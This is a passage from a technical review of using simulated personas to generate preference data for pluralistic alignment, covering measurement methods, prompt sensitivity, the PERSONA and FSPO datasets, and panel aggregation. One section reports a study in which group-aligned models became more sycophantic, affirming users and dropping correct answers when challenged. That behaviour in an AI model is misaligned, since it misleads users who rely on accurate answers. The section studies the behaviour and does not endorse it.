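A developer must also decide what counts as the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the options are A and B, the developer can read the probabilities of A and B directly, as Argyle and colleagues did with GPT-3. The developer can also have the model answer many times and count the answers, or ask it what percentage of the people the persona represents would choose A.

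When the answer is a single token, sampling many answers and counting them gives the same probabilities as reading them directly from the model, but takes more computation. The percentages a model states when asked come from a different process and can contradict those probabilities. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small Qwen model to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5 per cent of the time. The model gave "heads" a probability of 67.8 per cent. For five common types of distribution, it could identify the one it was supposed to follow in at least 90 per cent of cases, but its answers did not match that distribution. Larger models did no better without special training, and the best fix that required no training removed only 19 per cent of the error.

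*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) had already found this gap in opinion surveys. The models it tested are now outdated, but the size of the effect explains why researchers moved away from token probabilities. GPT-4's probabilities had an average total variation distance of 0.55 from the real answers of groups such as Democrats or women, which is worse than the 0.36 from giving every option an equal share. The distance was 0.28 when GPT-4 wrote out 30 answers in a row and 0.23 when it stated percentages.

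Newer models still show the gap. In Huang, Xie and colleagues' *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models described a population more accurately than they simulated it. In one-round economic games, Claude Opus 5's simulated choices were 26.7 points from people's on a 100-point scale, while the distribution it gave when describing people's choices was 8.9 points away. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the distances were 24.9 and 6.5. In one of these games, the dictator game, a player divides money with someone who has no say. All nine proprietary models had the same simulation error in this game, 25.8, which suggests that each model made the same division every time. Models trained specifically on records of human behaviour tended to simulate people more accurately than they described them.

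These methods give different results because they measure different things. A nurse persona asked to choose gives the most likely answer for a nurse. The same model may correctly answer 60 per cent when asked what share of retired nurses would pick the care home. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a large gap between the two methods in a test with travel choices. The model named very few places when it had to give one destination at a time, but listed 34 or 35 when it wrote out a whole distribution in one reply.

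Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, ran the largest comparison, using ten open models to simulate 32 million answers to American and German political surveys. They tested eight ways of getting an answer. Making the model output exactly one of the listed options best predicted how each individual voted. Having it state a percentage for each option best matched the distribution of answers within groups on three of the four surveys. Using token probabilities did poorly on both tasks, and letting the model reason at length first did not reliably help.

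Percentages are therefore the natural choice for distributional pluralism, and *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues for asking about the group directly instead of using role-play. A developer can turn a stated 60 per cent into training data by marking the care home as preferred in 60 of 100 pairs, but those hundred labels contain no more information than the one number. The labels also aren't tied to individual respondents, so if the developer draws them separately for each question, a simulated nurse may favour the care home in one pair and reject every kind of residential care in the next. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tries to keep each respondent's answers consistent by including up to three of their earlier answers in each new prompt.

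Percentages are also less trustworthy where nobody has run a poll. A model may have read about national attitudes to care homes, but not about these two discharge letters. Meister and colleagues found that their models did worse on people's interest in particular books than on political and cultural opinions, and choosing between two letters is more like choosing a book.

### How much the profile changes the answer

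Whichever method the developer uses, the profile can help only if its contents are relevant to the question. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites Hu and Collier's 2024 finding that the traits used in personas usually explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in how people labelled texts. This limit comes from variation among people, so a better model wouldn't remove it.

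Fröhling and colleagues then tested when personas do help. From each of four American and German surveys, they took the ten questions on which respondents agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least, and had six open models answer them with and without personas. With personas, the models matched respondents better on the low-agreement questions than on the high-agreement ones, and the reverse was true without personas. This is probably because a model's default answer is often the majority's. When nearly everyone agrees, that default is already right, so adding a persona can only make the answer less accurate.

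The results also depended on how each persona's five traits were chosen. They were best when the traits were selected by checking which survey answers correlated with the target question. They were worse when the models picked the traits, and the models' rankings of which traits mattered changed considerably from run to run. So the hospital needs some real answers about letters just to decide which facts about carers to put in a profile. Fröhling and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, irrelevant details such as names and favourite colours lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on tasks with right answers.

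Giving a model more text about a person does not reliably help either. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had models vote as 710 real politicians on 47 proposals. The larger models did better with a short list of facts than with a summary of the politician's Wikipedia page, but one of the two smaller models did consistently better with the summary. National party was the most useful fact. The best set-up scored 0.793 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.666 for always predicting a vote in favour.

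In some models, changing the persona barely changes the model's apparent preferences. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space*, searched the internals of 14 small open models for signs of which German party a persona would support. They measured the spread of support on a scale from 0, where everyone backs one party, to 1, where all parties have equal support. In one Qwen model, the spread stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 whatever the persona. Among real voters grouped by how left- or right-wing they were, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.88. These models are small and dated, and their internal signals may not match the answers they would give, but a developer can easily run a similar check on answers by swapping the profile and seeing whether they change.

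### Wording and order

Personas can also react too strongly to things that should matter little. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) repeated an experiment in which people read differently framed news about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus. The framing moved people's opinions by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, but moved those of demographic personas by 0.64 with a Qwen model and 0.45 with a Gemma model. This is a serious problem for preference labels because two responses nearly always differ in tone as well as content, and a persona may be choosing based on tone.

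Rewording a prompt can change results even when the meaning stays the same, and the size of the change is hard to predict. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2's agreement with human findings varied across three equivalent versions of the same demographic prompt by 1.3 points on one study and 13.3 on another.

It is tempting to assume that such errors average out over a large panel. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, explain why they don't. In their model, persona $i$ has a leaning $p_i$, and paraphrase $j$ changes the chance $p_{ij}$ that it answers yes:

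$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{ij}) = \operatorname{logit}(p_i) + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

The term $u_j$ is a shift that the paraphrase causes in every persona, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is a shift in one persona only. Let $\rho$ be the shared part of the variance that paraphrasing causes. Averaging over $N$ personas and $M$ paraphrases leaves error variance proportional to

$$\frac{\rho}{M} + \frac{1-\rho}{NM}.$$

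For the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, Helm and Priebe estimated $\rho$ at 0.45. With 50 personas and one wording, the expression equals 0.461. Raising the panel to 1,000 personas lowers it only to 0.451, while using ten wordings with the original 50 personas lowers it to 0.046.

Their experiment split 50 ways of saying that a customer wants sneakers into two halves and tested whether shopper personas preferred one half to the other. All 50 meant the same thing, so any preference found would be a false alarm. A standard statistical test, meant to give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, gave one 20 per cent of the time with 10 Mistral personas and 59 per cent with 50. With more personas, chance differences in wording were more likely to register as a preference.

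Helm and Priebe's replacement treats each paraphrase, rather than each persona, as one piece of evidence. It calculates the average difference between the two options for each paraphrase, randomly flips the signs of those differences many times, and checks how often the result is as large as the real one. Five paraphrases allow only 32 patterns of signs, and the two most extreme make up 6.25 per cent of them, so an exact version of the test needs at least six paraphrases to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold. With the same number of queries to 50 Mistral personas, the test detected a real difference between sneakers and boots every time when 20 paraphrases were asked five times each, but 49 per cent of the time when five paraphrases were asked 20 times each.

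Paraphrasing does not remove the effect of the model itself. Answers from an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model favored sneakers, while those from a Qwen model of the same size favored boots.

The order of the options can have a similar effect. Suppose a persona picks the one-page letter 80 per cent of the time when it comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second. A developer who always shows it first records a strong preference, but the average over both orders is 60 per cent. Ahnert and colleagues tested how often simulated respondents gave the same answer when the options were reversed or relabelled, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their larger models scored 0.74 when they had to output a listed option, but only 0.27 when the researchers read the answer from token probabilities. Many studies don't check this. Suchecki and Florès kept the order of both options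 and persona traits fixed, which they list as a limitation.

The order of the questions also matters. When *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) randomised it, the panel's average error fell from 16.8 to 14.8 points, though most of the error remained. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) shuffled the answer options for personas run on GPT-6-sol and also found that most of the error remained. Their answers were on average 31 points from the public's with the options in their original order and 33 points away with the options shuffled. On housing, 98.8 per cent of the personas put one policy in their top two, compared with 33.7 per cent of people. Changing the order did not correct this firm but mistaken preference.

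### A procedure for the discharge letters

Before collecting labels on the two letters, the hospital could take these steps:

1. **Fix the framing.** Try role-play and prediction on a few dozen choices that real carers have already made, and keep whichever comes closer. Use the same words for every persona, and repeat the trial whenever the model changes.
2. **Swap the order.** Show each pair both ways round. If the winner changes with the order, record a tie. Deleting such pairs would remove the close choices and make the panel look more decided than it is.
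3. **Paraphrase.** Write at least six versions of the request and check that they mean the same thing. Asking every persona all six in both orders takes 12 queries per pair. A cheaper way is to give each persona one version at random, much as *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* does with its instructions and persona descriptions. The panel's average then no longer depends on a single wording, although two personas may now differ only because they received different versions.
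4. **Include questions on which the groups agree.** The evidence of agreement has to come from people. Suppose a survey shows that carers and doctors alike want the letter to list every change in medication. If carer and doctor personas differ by 15 points on that question, the hospital should not make much of a 20-point difference between them on the length of the letter.

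## Training a model on preferences that personas supply

After these checks, the hospital has to turn its persona labels into preference pairs and decide what information to include with each pair when training the model. If it leaves the personas out, the labels are pooled and the model learns the larger group's preferences, as in the care home example. It could also put the persona's profile in the prompt, include some of the same persona's earlier choices, or train a separate model for each group. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly on questions about politics, films and travel.

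### Writing the preferred answer to order

The two discharge letters exist before any persona sees them, so the persona only has to choose. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, instead had a model write the preferred answer to fit the persona. They built their dataset in five steps:

1. They sampled records from American census microdata and had GPT-4 reject implausible combinations, about 8.5 per cent of them. They added personality scores in realistic proportions, and drew values, quirks and mannerisms from a list they had compiled by hand. GPT-4 wrote the open-ended parts, such as lifestyle. This produced 1,586 profiles.
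2. They took 8,011 questions from the PRISM study of chatbot preferences. They dropped very short prompts and those without a question mark, then had GPT-4 remove questions unlikely to divide opinion, which left 3,868.
3. They matched questions to personas at random. When people pick their own topics, a model can learn to guess the person from the topic and repeat that group's usual opinion.
4. GPT-4 answered each question without seeing a profile. It then read the profile, criticised its own answer from the persona's standpoint, and rewrote it without openly mentioning the persona's traits.
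5. They recorded the rewrite as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. Each persona has 200 pairs, which makes 317,200 in all, half for training and half for testing.

In these steps, Castricato and colleagues assumed that each persona would prefer the answer rewritten for it, instead of having the persona choose. They tested this assumption by having GPT-4 play the persona and pick between the original answer and the rewrite. It picked the rewrite 96 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 had written both answers and had revised one of them to please the persona it was now playing.

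There is also a simpler explanation for the 96 per cent. The rewrite instructions described every persona as someone who "prefers short answers" and would hate a long suggestion, even though the dataset is meant to capture how people differ. They also required fewer tokens than the original. If GPT-4 followed these instructions, the preferred answer is nearly always the shorter one. A judge could then identify it without reading the profile, and a model in training could lower its loss just by writing less. A useful control would be to show each persona an answer rewritten for somebody else. If a retired woman in California also picks the rewrite meant for a teenager in Ohio, the preference isn't specific to her profile.

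### What the human check tested

Castricato and colleagues also compared the models with people. They recruited 80 participants online and assigned each of them one of 20 personas, with four people per persona. The participants saw ten questions with two answers each and chose the answer they thought their persona would prefer. The researchers told them to ignore their own preferences.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

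$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if they chose independently. Kappa between GPT-4 and the participants was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If each answer wins half the time, chance agreement is 50 per cent, and those values mean that GPT-4 and the participants agreed on 80 to 90 per cent of questions.

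This agreement is good evidence that people and GPT-4 interpret a profile similarly, but it is no evidence about the people the profile describes, because the study did not collect their preferences. If the participants and GPT-4 share a stereotype of elderly churchgoers, they will agree about what an elderly churchgoer wants and kappa will be high, even if actual elderly churchgoers want something else.

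The check also doesn't show which model imitates personas best, because the paper describes Llama 3 70B's results inconsistently. The text puts it among the models that agreed most with people, but a figure caption lists it both in that group and among the models with relatively low accuracy. The conference version of *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2025) still contains both statements.

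PERSONA Bench, a benchmark built from the same data, measures how well a model tailors an answer to a persona. A judge model checks the answer against the profile and marks whether the answer still needs revision. Models that were not given the profile passed about 5 per cent of the time. Models did best when they first summarised the parts of the profile relevant to the question. Those summaries most often left out age and lifestyle, although age is one of the traits that published personas most often include.

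A high score on such a benchmark means that an answer fits the judge model's version of the persona, which may differ from another judge's. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the reactions of 1,000 simulated people to train a small assistant that offers help unprompted, then had three models play the users who judged it. When GPT-4.1, which had also helped generate the training data, played the users, the assistant's decisions about when to offer help matched their wishes 88 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 40 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama nevertheless gave the assistant the highest ratings for quality.

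### One persona, from profile to training pair

The table illustrates Castricato and colleagues' method using one of the profiles they print in full, that of a 73-year-old woman. The profile is shortened here, and the question and both answers are invented.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Profile | Woman, 73, born in the Philippines, naturalised US citizen, married, retired manager, income of \$178,900, liberal, Democrat, Christian. Extremely open and outgoing, not very agreeable. Gardens, reads, spends time outdoors |
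| Question | Is it wrong to move a parent into a care home? |
| GPT-4's answer without the profile | It depends on your parent's health, your family's means and what everyone wants. Many people feel guilty, but a good home can offer safety and company. Visit a few together and talk to a doctor before you decide. |
| GPT-4's answer rewritten for her | It isn't wrong, but try help at home first. Family nearby and a garden to sit in can do as much good as nursing. |
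| Training pair | The question, with the rewritten answer preferred and the first answer rejected |

The profile contains no view about care homes, so GPT-4 has to infer one from the rest. It might infer from her Filipino ancestry that she would want the family to provide the care. It might equally infer from her liberal politics and bluntness that she would have no patience with guilt about care homes, and write an answer recommending one. Either answer would enter the dataset as her preference, and the 96 per cent check would probably approve it, since GPT-4 would be using the same profile and the same associations.

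Before training, each answer is as likely as it was in the starting model, so $g_w$ and $g_l$ are both zero and the DPO loss on the pair is 0.69. If $g_w$ is 2 and $g_l$ is −3 after some training, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.47. If the prompt included the profile, the model has learned something about answering people like her, but without the profile it has learned to favor "try help at home first" over a balanced answer whoever is asking.

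Pooling pairs of this kind causes a different problem from pooling the votes in the care home example. Suppose another persona's rewrite recommends the home. In both pairs the rejected response is a balanced answer, and neither pair compares the two recommendations. The data therefore record that both personas dislike balanced answers, although neither was asked about that, and don't show which recommendation each would choose. A developer who wants to know how a group divides needs pairs in which both personas judge the same two responses, as they do in the hospital's pairs.

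### Learning to read a stranger's choices

PERSONA provides a dataset and a test, but as Singh and colleagues point out, it does not show that a model trained on the data personalises well. Their method, FSPO (few-shot preference optimization), trains a model to infer what a user likes from a few of the user's choices, so the developer doesn't need a profile of the user.

The part of Singh and colleagues' data closest to stakeholder work comes from 1,500 personas who answered everyday questions. The researchers generated 30 personas for each combination of demographic traits, then had a model write the questions. Some were questions anyone might ask, and others were tied to a trait, such as an older person's question about retirement. To get responses that differed, they had a model list several viewpoints on each question and then answer from each one separately. They also used several models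 to write the answers. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between answers to the same question was 0.71 with this method, compared with 0.94 for a single model sampled normally.

A model then chose between responses for each persona, with every pair presented in both orders. Singh and colleagues discarded a pair if the winner changed with the order, instead of recording a tie. They did the same when calculating win rates, so those results exclude the closest comparisons.

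One of their published pairs contains two responses to a request for a film for family night. The persona is a 46-year-old journalist who cares about social issues and sustainable practices and values substance over presentation. She prefers *Hunt for the Wilderpeople*, a New Zealand film about a rebellious boy and his foster uncle, to a documentary about how trees communicate. Nothing in the profile indicates whether she has a family, and her interest in sustainability and substance could just as easily lead her to prefer the documentary.

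Thin profiles produce arbitrary labels. For example, a persona with no stated diet might prefer vegan cakes in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. To address this, Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o go through each persona's pairs one at a time and choose the response that fit the profile. If the profile didn't settle the choice, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a line to the profile so that a later judge would pick the same one. A model then labelled the pairs again using the fuller profile.

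They measured the effect with entropy, which for a choice between two responses ranges from 0 nats, when the label is always the same, to 0.69, when both labels are equally likely. Average entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, as if a persona had gone from picking its favourite 66 per cent of the time to picking it 97 per cent of the time.

All of this extra consistency comes from invented facts, as in the hospital's model-written portrait of the daughter. Singh and colleagues argue that picking at random guards against stereotypes, because the added detail doesn't depend on what a model expects of a 46-year-old journalist. That is a fair point, but random picks don't reproduce a population either. If GPT-4o tossed a coin to decide whether each persona avoids meat, about half of them would avoid it, whatever the share among real people. Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when the personas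 disagreed too much with one another, so they partly decided how much disagreement the dataset contains.

For their purpose this may not matter. During training, the model sees four or eight choices by one persona and then a new question, and it has to favour the response which that persona preferred. It repeats this for persona after persona, with different samples of choices. Eight choices between two responses can distinguish at most $2^8$, or 256, kinds of user. Singh and colleagues mostly used a relative of DPO called IPO, whose loss is

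$$\left(g_w - g_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The values of $g$ now depend on the earlier choices as well as the question. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between $g_w$ and $g_l$ widens, while IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap of $1/(2\beta)$. Ordinary DPO did almost as well in the tests.

A model trained this way can recommend family care to a user whose earlier choices resemble those of the forty per cent who favour it, instead of giving everyone the majority's answer about the care home. The personas stand in for users during training. They have to be varied and consistent enough to teach the model to infer preferences from choices, but they don't have to represent real people accurately, because each real user later supplies their own choices.

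Singh and colleagues also trained a version that first writes a description of the user and then answers. This is possible only because each synthetic user comes with a true profile that the researchers can compare with the description. In one example, the true persona is a 53-year-old travel writer who values long-term financial security and likes dark humour. The model described her as a thoughtful nature lover who puts personal growth above possessions, and suggested that she volunteer at a community garden. Singh and colleagues consider this a good match. The description captures some of her outlook but misses her work, and it would fit many other people.

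These win rates are for synthetic users who were not in the training data, with GPT-4o as the judge. Each compares the trained model with the starting model, Llama 3.2 3B, which had no information about the user.

| Method | What it knows about the user | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model with examples in the prompt | Earlier choices | 63.2% |
| Ordinary preference training (IPO) | Nothing | 72.4% |
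| FSPO | Earlier choices | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description first | Earlier choices | 90.3% |
| Starting model with the true profile in the prompt | The full profile | 90.9% |

A developer who already has a good profile may not need to train a model, since putting the profile in the prompt worked as well as the best trained version. Training helped when the model was given only earlier choices. FSPO won 65.7 per cent of comparisons with one earlier choice and 82.6 per cent with eight.

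### Fifty people and eleven questions

Singh and colleagues then tested the trained model with 50 people, recruited online and divided evenly by gender and continent. Each participant first chose between responses to nine questions, which gave the model information about their tastes. For 11 further questions, they compared FSPO's personalised answer with one from another model. They preferred FSPO's answer 68 per cent of the time against the starting model, and 72 per cent against a version fine-tuned on the synthetic data to imitate responses with varied viewpoints.

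Singh and colleagues controlled their comparison in ways that PERSONA did not. They matched the answers for length (around 250 words), layout and number of viewpoints, and randomised their order. Answer length therefore doesn't explain FSPO's win. However, the test is less like ordinary use, where answers differ in all of these respects.

It is hard to tell how much of FSPO's win came from personalisation, because the human study did not include a model with ordinary preference training. On the synthetic users, such a model had beaten the starting model 72 per cent of the time, though it was given no information about the individual. Some of FSPO's success with people may therefore come from answers that are better for everyone, especially since larger models wrote many of the responses it learned from. The researchers could test this by showing each participant an answer personalised for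 a different participant. If those answers won as often as the participant's own, personalisation would have contributed nothing to the win.

The result supports using synthetic users to teach a model how to learn from real ones, a more modest use of personas than having them represent stakeholders. The study did not test whether personas can stand in for people. The model responded to choices the participants made themselves, and nobody checked whether a 51-year-old artist in Asia shares the tastes of the 51-year-old artist in the dataset.

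The subject matter also limits where the result applies. Singh and colleagues deliberately excluded questions about values and kept to recommendations, such as travel, where reinforcing somebody's bias would do little harm. Deciding whether a frail parent should enter a care home is outside that range. The discharge letter is closer to it, since the choice is partly about layout and length, but leaving out an explanation can have consequences that a poor film recommendation would not.

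An appendix reports one test on value-laden questions, using PRISM users whom the model had not seen. In 82.8 per cent of cases, FSPO picked the response that the user had preferred, against 61.7 per cent for ordinary preference training. This gap is large, but both methods appear to have learned from PRISM's own data. If so, the result supports showing a model someone's earlier choices and is not evidence about persona labels. The scores also can't be compared with Ryan and colleagues' lower scores on PRISM, because they kept only pairs on which judge models disagreed.

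Xuan and colleagues also ran a test with people. They trained an assistant on about 100,000 reactions by simulated users to offers of help during an imaginary week, along with the reply that each user would have liked. They then showed 34 participants short everyday scenes with two replies, one from the trained assistant and one from an assistant without personalisation. Participants preferred the trained assistant's reply in 62 per cent of comparisons, often because its timing was better or it asked before acting.

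The personalised replies in that test seem to have been fitted to simulated users rather than to the participants. If so, the 62 per cent can't reflect the participants' individual tastes. The assistant had probably learned behaviour that most people appreciate, such as not interrupting somebody at work. Personas may supply such preferences well, but a developer who already knows that most people dislike interruptions gains little from simulating a thousand users to find that out.

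Xuan and colleagues also varied the number of personas in the training data. Going from 10 to 100 improved the assistant considerably, but going from 100 to 1,000 brought no further gain and slightly lowered some scores. They attribute this to the additional personas mostly repeating preferences already in the data. Singh and colleagues found that more data helped. Their win rate rose from 70 to 83 per cent when they used all of each user's preferences instead of a tenth. The findings are compatible because Singh and colleagues added more choices by the same personas, not new personas.

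### What else changes in the model

Developers who train a model for a group normally check whether the model's opinions now match the group's. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also checked whether the training changed the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or honest judgement.

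The study took its preferences from people's answers to Pew surveys and sorted the respondents into 13 groups by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. A model turned each survey question into a chat message and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. The reply arguing for a group's most common answer became the preferred response, and a reply arguing for another answer became the rejected one. The training data therefore gave each group a single opinion on every question. A panel of personas that all give their group's typical answer would produce much the same data, so the side effects of this training are relevant to persona labels too.

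Zhao and colleagues adapted four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to every group in three ways, making 156 versions. They put a one-line persona in the prompt, fine-tuned the model to imitate the preferred replies, or trained it with DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The persona line described the user to the model rather than telling it to speak for the group.

To measure sycophancy, they used three sets of material:

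- 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by authors whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 5 for how warmly they affirmed the author, how much they hedged, and how far they accepted the author's version of events.
- 1,002 factual questions, asked both with and without a hint from the user, who sometimes suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one.
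- 1,000 questions after which the user objected to the answer and asked, "Are you sure?"

None of these prompts named a group, and the fine-tuned models answered without a persona. Before any adaptation, the models matched a group's most common answer 40 per cent of the time, averaged over the four models and 13 groups.

| Method | Matched the group's most common answer | Accuracy lost when the user was misleading | Hedging (1 to 5) |
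|---|---|---|---|
| Persona in the prompt | 41% | 4.1 points | 3.3 |
| Imitating preferred replies | 45% | 7.6 points | 1.9 |
| DPO | 47% | 5.1 points | 3.3 |

DPO brought the models closest to the groups and changed them less in other ways than imitation did. Imitation made the models much blunter: hedging fell in all 52 versions, by more than a point on the five-point scale. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DPO changes less because its loss keeps the model close to its starting version. Another reason may be that the researchers had filtered out every reply that hedged. A model that imitates the preferred replies therefore learns never to hedge, whereas DPO compares two equally blunt replies, so bluntness doesn't distinguish the preferred one. By the same reasoning, the length instruction in PERSONA is more worrying, because the preferred and rejected answers there differ in length and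 DPO would learn from that difference.

The same amount of training also helped some groups more than others. With DPO, the match with Democrats' answers rose from 40 to 53 per cent, while the match with Republicans' rose from 35 to 42. For women it rose from 39 to 48 per cent, and for men from 41 to 44. Zhao and colleagues don't call this unfair, since some groups' answers may be further from the starting model's or less consistent. But a developer can't assume that giving every group the same number of labels will make the model represent them equally well.

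The side effects also differed by group. Models trained with DPO on Democrats' answers affirmed the Reddit authors slightly more than those trained on Republicans' answers, scoring 2.9 compared with 2.7 on the five-point scale. When a user challenged them, the Democrat-aligned models changed a right answer to a wrong one on 10 per cent of questions, and the Republican-aligned models did so on 13 per cent. These differences are small, and Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of them may be due to chance. Group made a detectable difference on three of the seven measures of sycophancy, while changes on the other four depended more on the starting model.

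A single sycophancy score would hide much of this, because a model can become warmer towards users while becoming less willing to accept their version of events. For nine of the 52 versions trained with DPO, the average of the seven measures barely changed even though at least one measure moved by more than a standard deviation.

Some of what the tests counted as sycophancy is probably a change in the models' opinions. One Reddit author left work for five hours when his grandmother went into hospital, then cut short his lunch break after his supervisor accused him of taking advantage. A Democrat-aligned model excused him and blamed the employer, while a Republican-aligned one defended workplace rules. The most similar question in the training data asked people whether they had reduced their working hours to balance work and family, and the most common answers from Democrats and Republicans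 were opposite. The models may have applied those answers to a new case rather than flattered the user. Zhao and colleagues accept this reading, and point out that the Democrat-aligned models could judge an author more critically while affirming him more warmly.

A hospital that trains a model on carers' choices between letters teaches it how long a letter should be, but may also change how it responds when a carer questions a correct dose. The hospital can test this easily by asking the model the same factual questions about medicines before and after training, challenging each correct answer, and counting how often the model changes its answer.

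## Combining several personas into one answer

Even if the hospital trains separate models on carers' and patients' choices, it sends each family a single letter that the patient, the daughter and the district nurse all have to use. A developer can combine different groups' preferences by pooling their labels during training or by consulting several personas each time the model answers. The second method lets the developer see how much weight each persona has and change it without retraining.

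### A panel behind the model

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) built the system that later ones have adapted. They fine-tuned six copies of a small Mistral model, each on news or social media text from the American left, centre or right. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment, and a larger model uses the comments to answer. The procedure differs for each kind of pluralism.

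For an Overton answer, the larger model summarises all six comments. For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best reflects the perspective the user named, and answers from that one alone. For a distributional answer, it takes the question six times, each time with a different comment in the prompt, and the system averages the resulting answer probabilities:

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, d_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i = 1.$$

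Here $d_i$ is the set of probabilities after reading comment $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that community, such as the share of voters registered with its party.

The summaries covered 68.5 per cent more of the relevant values than the alternatives did on average, but coverage was still low. ChatGPT's summaries included 29 per cent of the values on a reference list, or 38 per cent when the panel also had models trained on text about the cultures of different continents. Only about half of the community comments were reflected at all in the final answer, so a developer who consults six personas can't assume that the answer reflects all six. A third of the answer's sentences contained material that no community model had supplied.

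Selecting one comment helped less, with ChatGPT picking the most common answer of a given American group 56 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent without the panel. Averaging brought its answers closer to those of people in different countries, cutting the Jensen-Shannon distance (which is 0 when two distributions match) from 0.435 to 0.316. Feng and colleagues also tested averaging on moral dilemmas, where they assumed that the right distribution for an ambiguous case was 50:50. That test favours the method, because averaging opposed comments pulls the result towards an even split even when people are not evenly split.

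Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, replaced the trained community models with personas generated for each case, so the developer doesn't have to train anything. In their system, EthosAgents, DeepSeek-R1 generates six personas, each with a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stakeholder role. One example is a "Public Health Steward", a utilitarian who stresses the duty to reduce harm across the population. A small Qwen model writes a comment of about 180 words for each persona, and the main model then summarises, selects or averages as before.

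Zhong and colleagues tested the summaries on 1,649 health situations, each with a list of relevant values, rights and duties. The scores measure how much of the list an answer covered.

| Main model | No panel | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8% | 15.4% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6% | 22.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4% | 22.3% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9% | 24.5% | 25.4% |
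| Llama 2 13B | 19.4% | 14.8% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3% | 25.1% | 42.7% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 26.7% | 18.1% | 21.1% |

The invented roles beat the political communities on every model, but for Gemma and ChatGPT, using no panel worked best. Some of the figures are doubtful. Zhong and colleagues give the EthosAgents score for Qwen2.5 14B as 42.7 per cent in one place and 25.5 in another, and the lower figure would put EthosAgents behind the plain model. Three of their scores lie outside the confidence intervals reported for them.

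It isn't clear that combining viewpoints produced the gains in coverage. With Qwen2.5 7B, coverage was 32.4% with no persona, 38.0% with one, 43.7% with three and 44.3% with six. Nearly half of the improvement came with the first persona, when there was nothing to combine. Every persona was instructed to name two or three moral values and the relevant rights or duties, which is what the test counts. A useful control would be to give the plain model the same instruction without a persona.

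EthosAgents did better in the other two modes. It had the highest accuracy on nearly every model when it selected one persona, and it came closest to the reference distributions on all seven models when it averaged across personas.

### Counting the same view twice

Voter registration data can supply weights for Democrat and Republican personas, but no equivalent data exists for invented roles such as Public Health Steward. The obvious default for these roles is to weight every persona equally, but the result then depends on how many personas happen to hold each view.

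Suppose a panel on the care home question has two personas with equal weights. A retired nurse from Leeds always recommends the home, and a retired teacher always recommends family care, so the answer splits 50 to 50. If the developer adds a second retired nurse, from Bradford, who also always recommends the home, the split becomes 67 to 33, although nobody's opinion has changed. Training on the three personas' pooled labels would magnify this imbalance, as it did the 60:40 split. At $\beta = 0.1$, odds of 2 to 1 would become 1,024 to 1.

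When a model writes all the personas, some are likely to be near-copies of each other. Zhong and colleagues examined a case about refusing to share junk food with a morbidly obese person, in which at least three of the six personas argued from health. If the personas had been weighted equally, health arguments would have received at least half the total weight, regardless of how many people see the matter that way.

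*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) presents a weighting method that corrects for near-duplicates. It was designed for social media feeds that someone floods with variations of one post, but it works for anything with a measurable distance between items. Applied to personas, the method links any two that are closer than a cut-off distance, and treats linked personas with the same neighbours as one group. Each group gets the same weight, which is divided among its members. Because any single cut-off would be arbitrary, the method averages over all cut-offs up to a limit.

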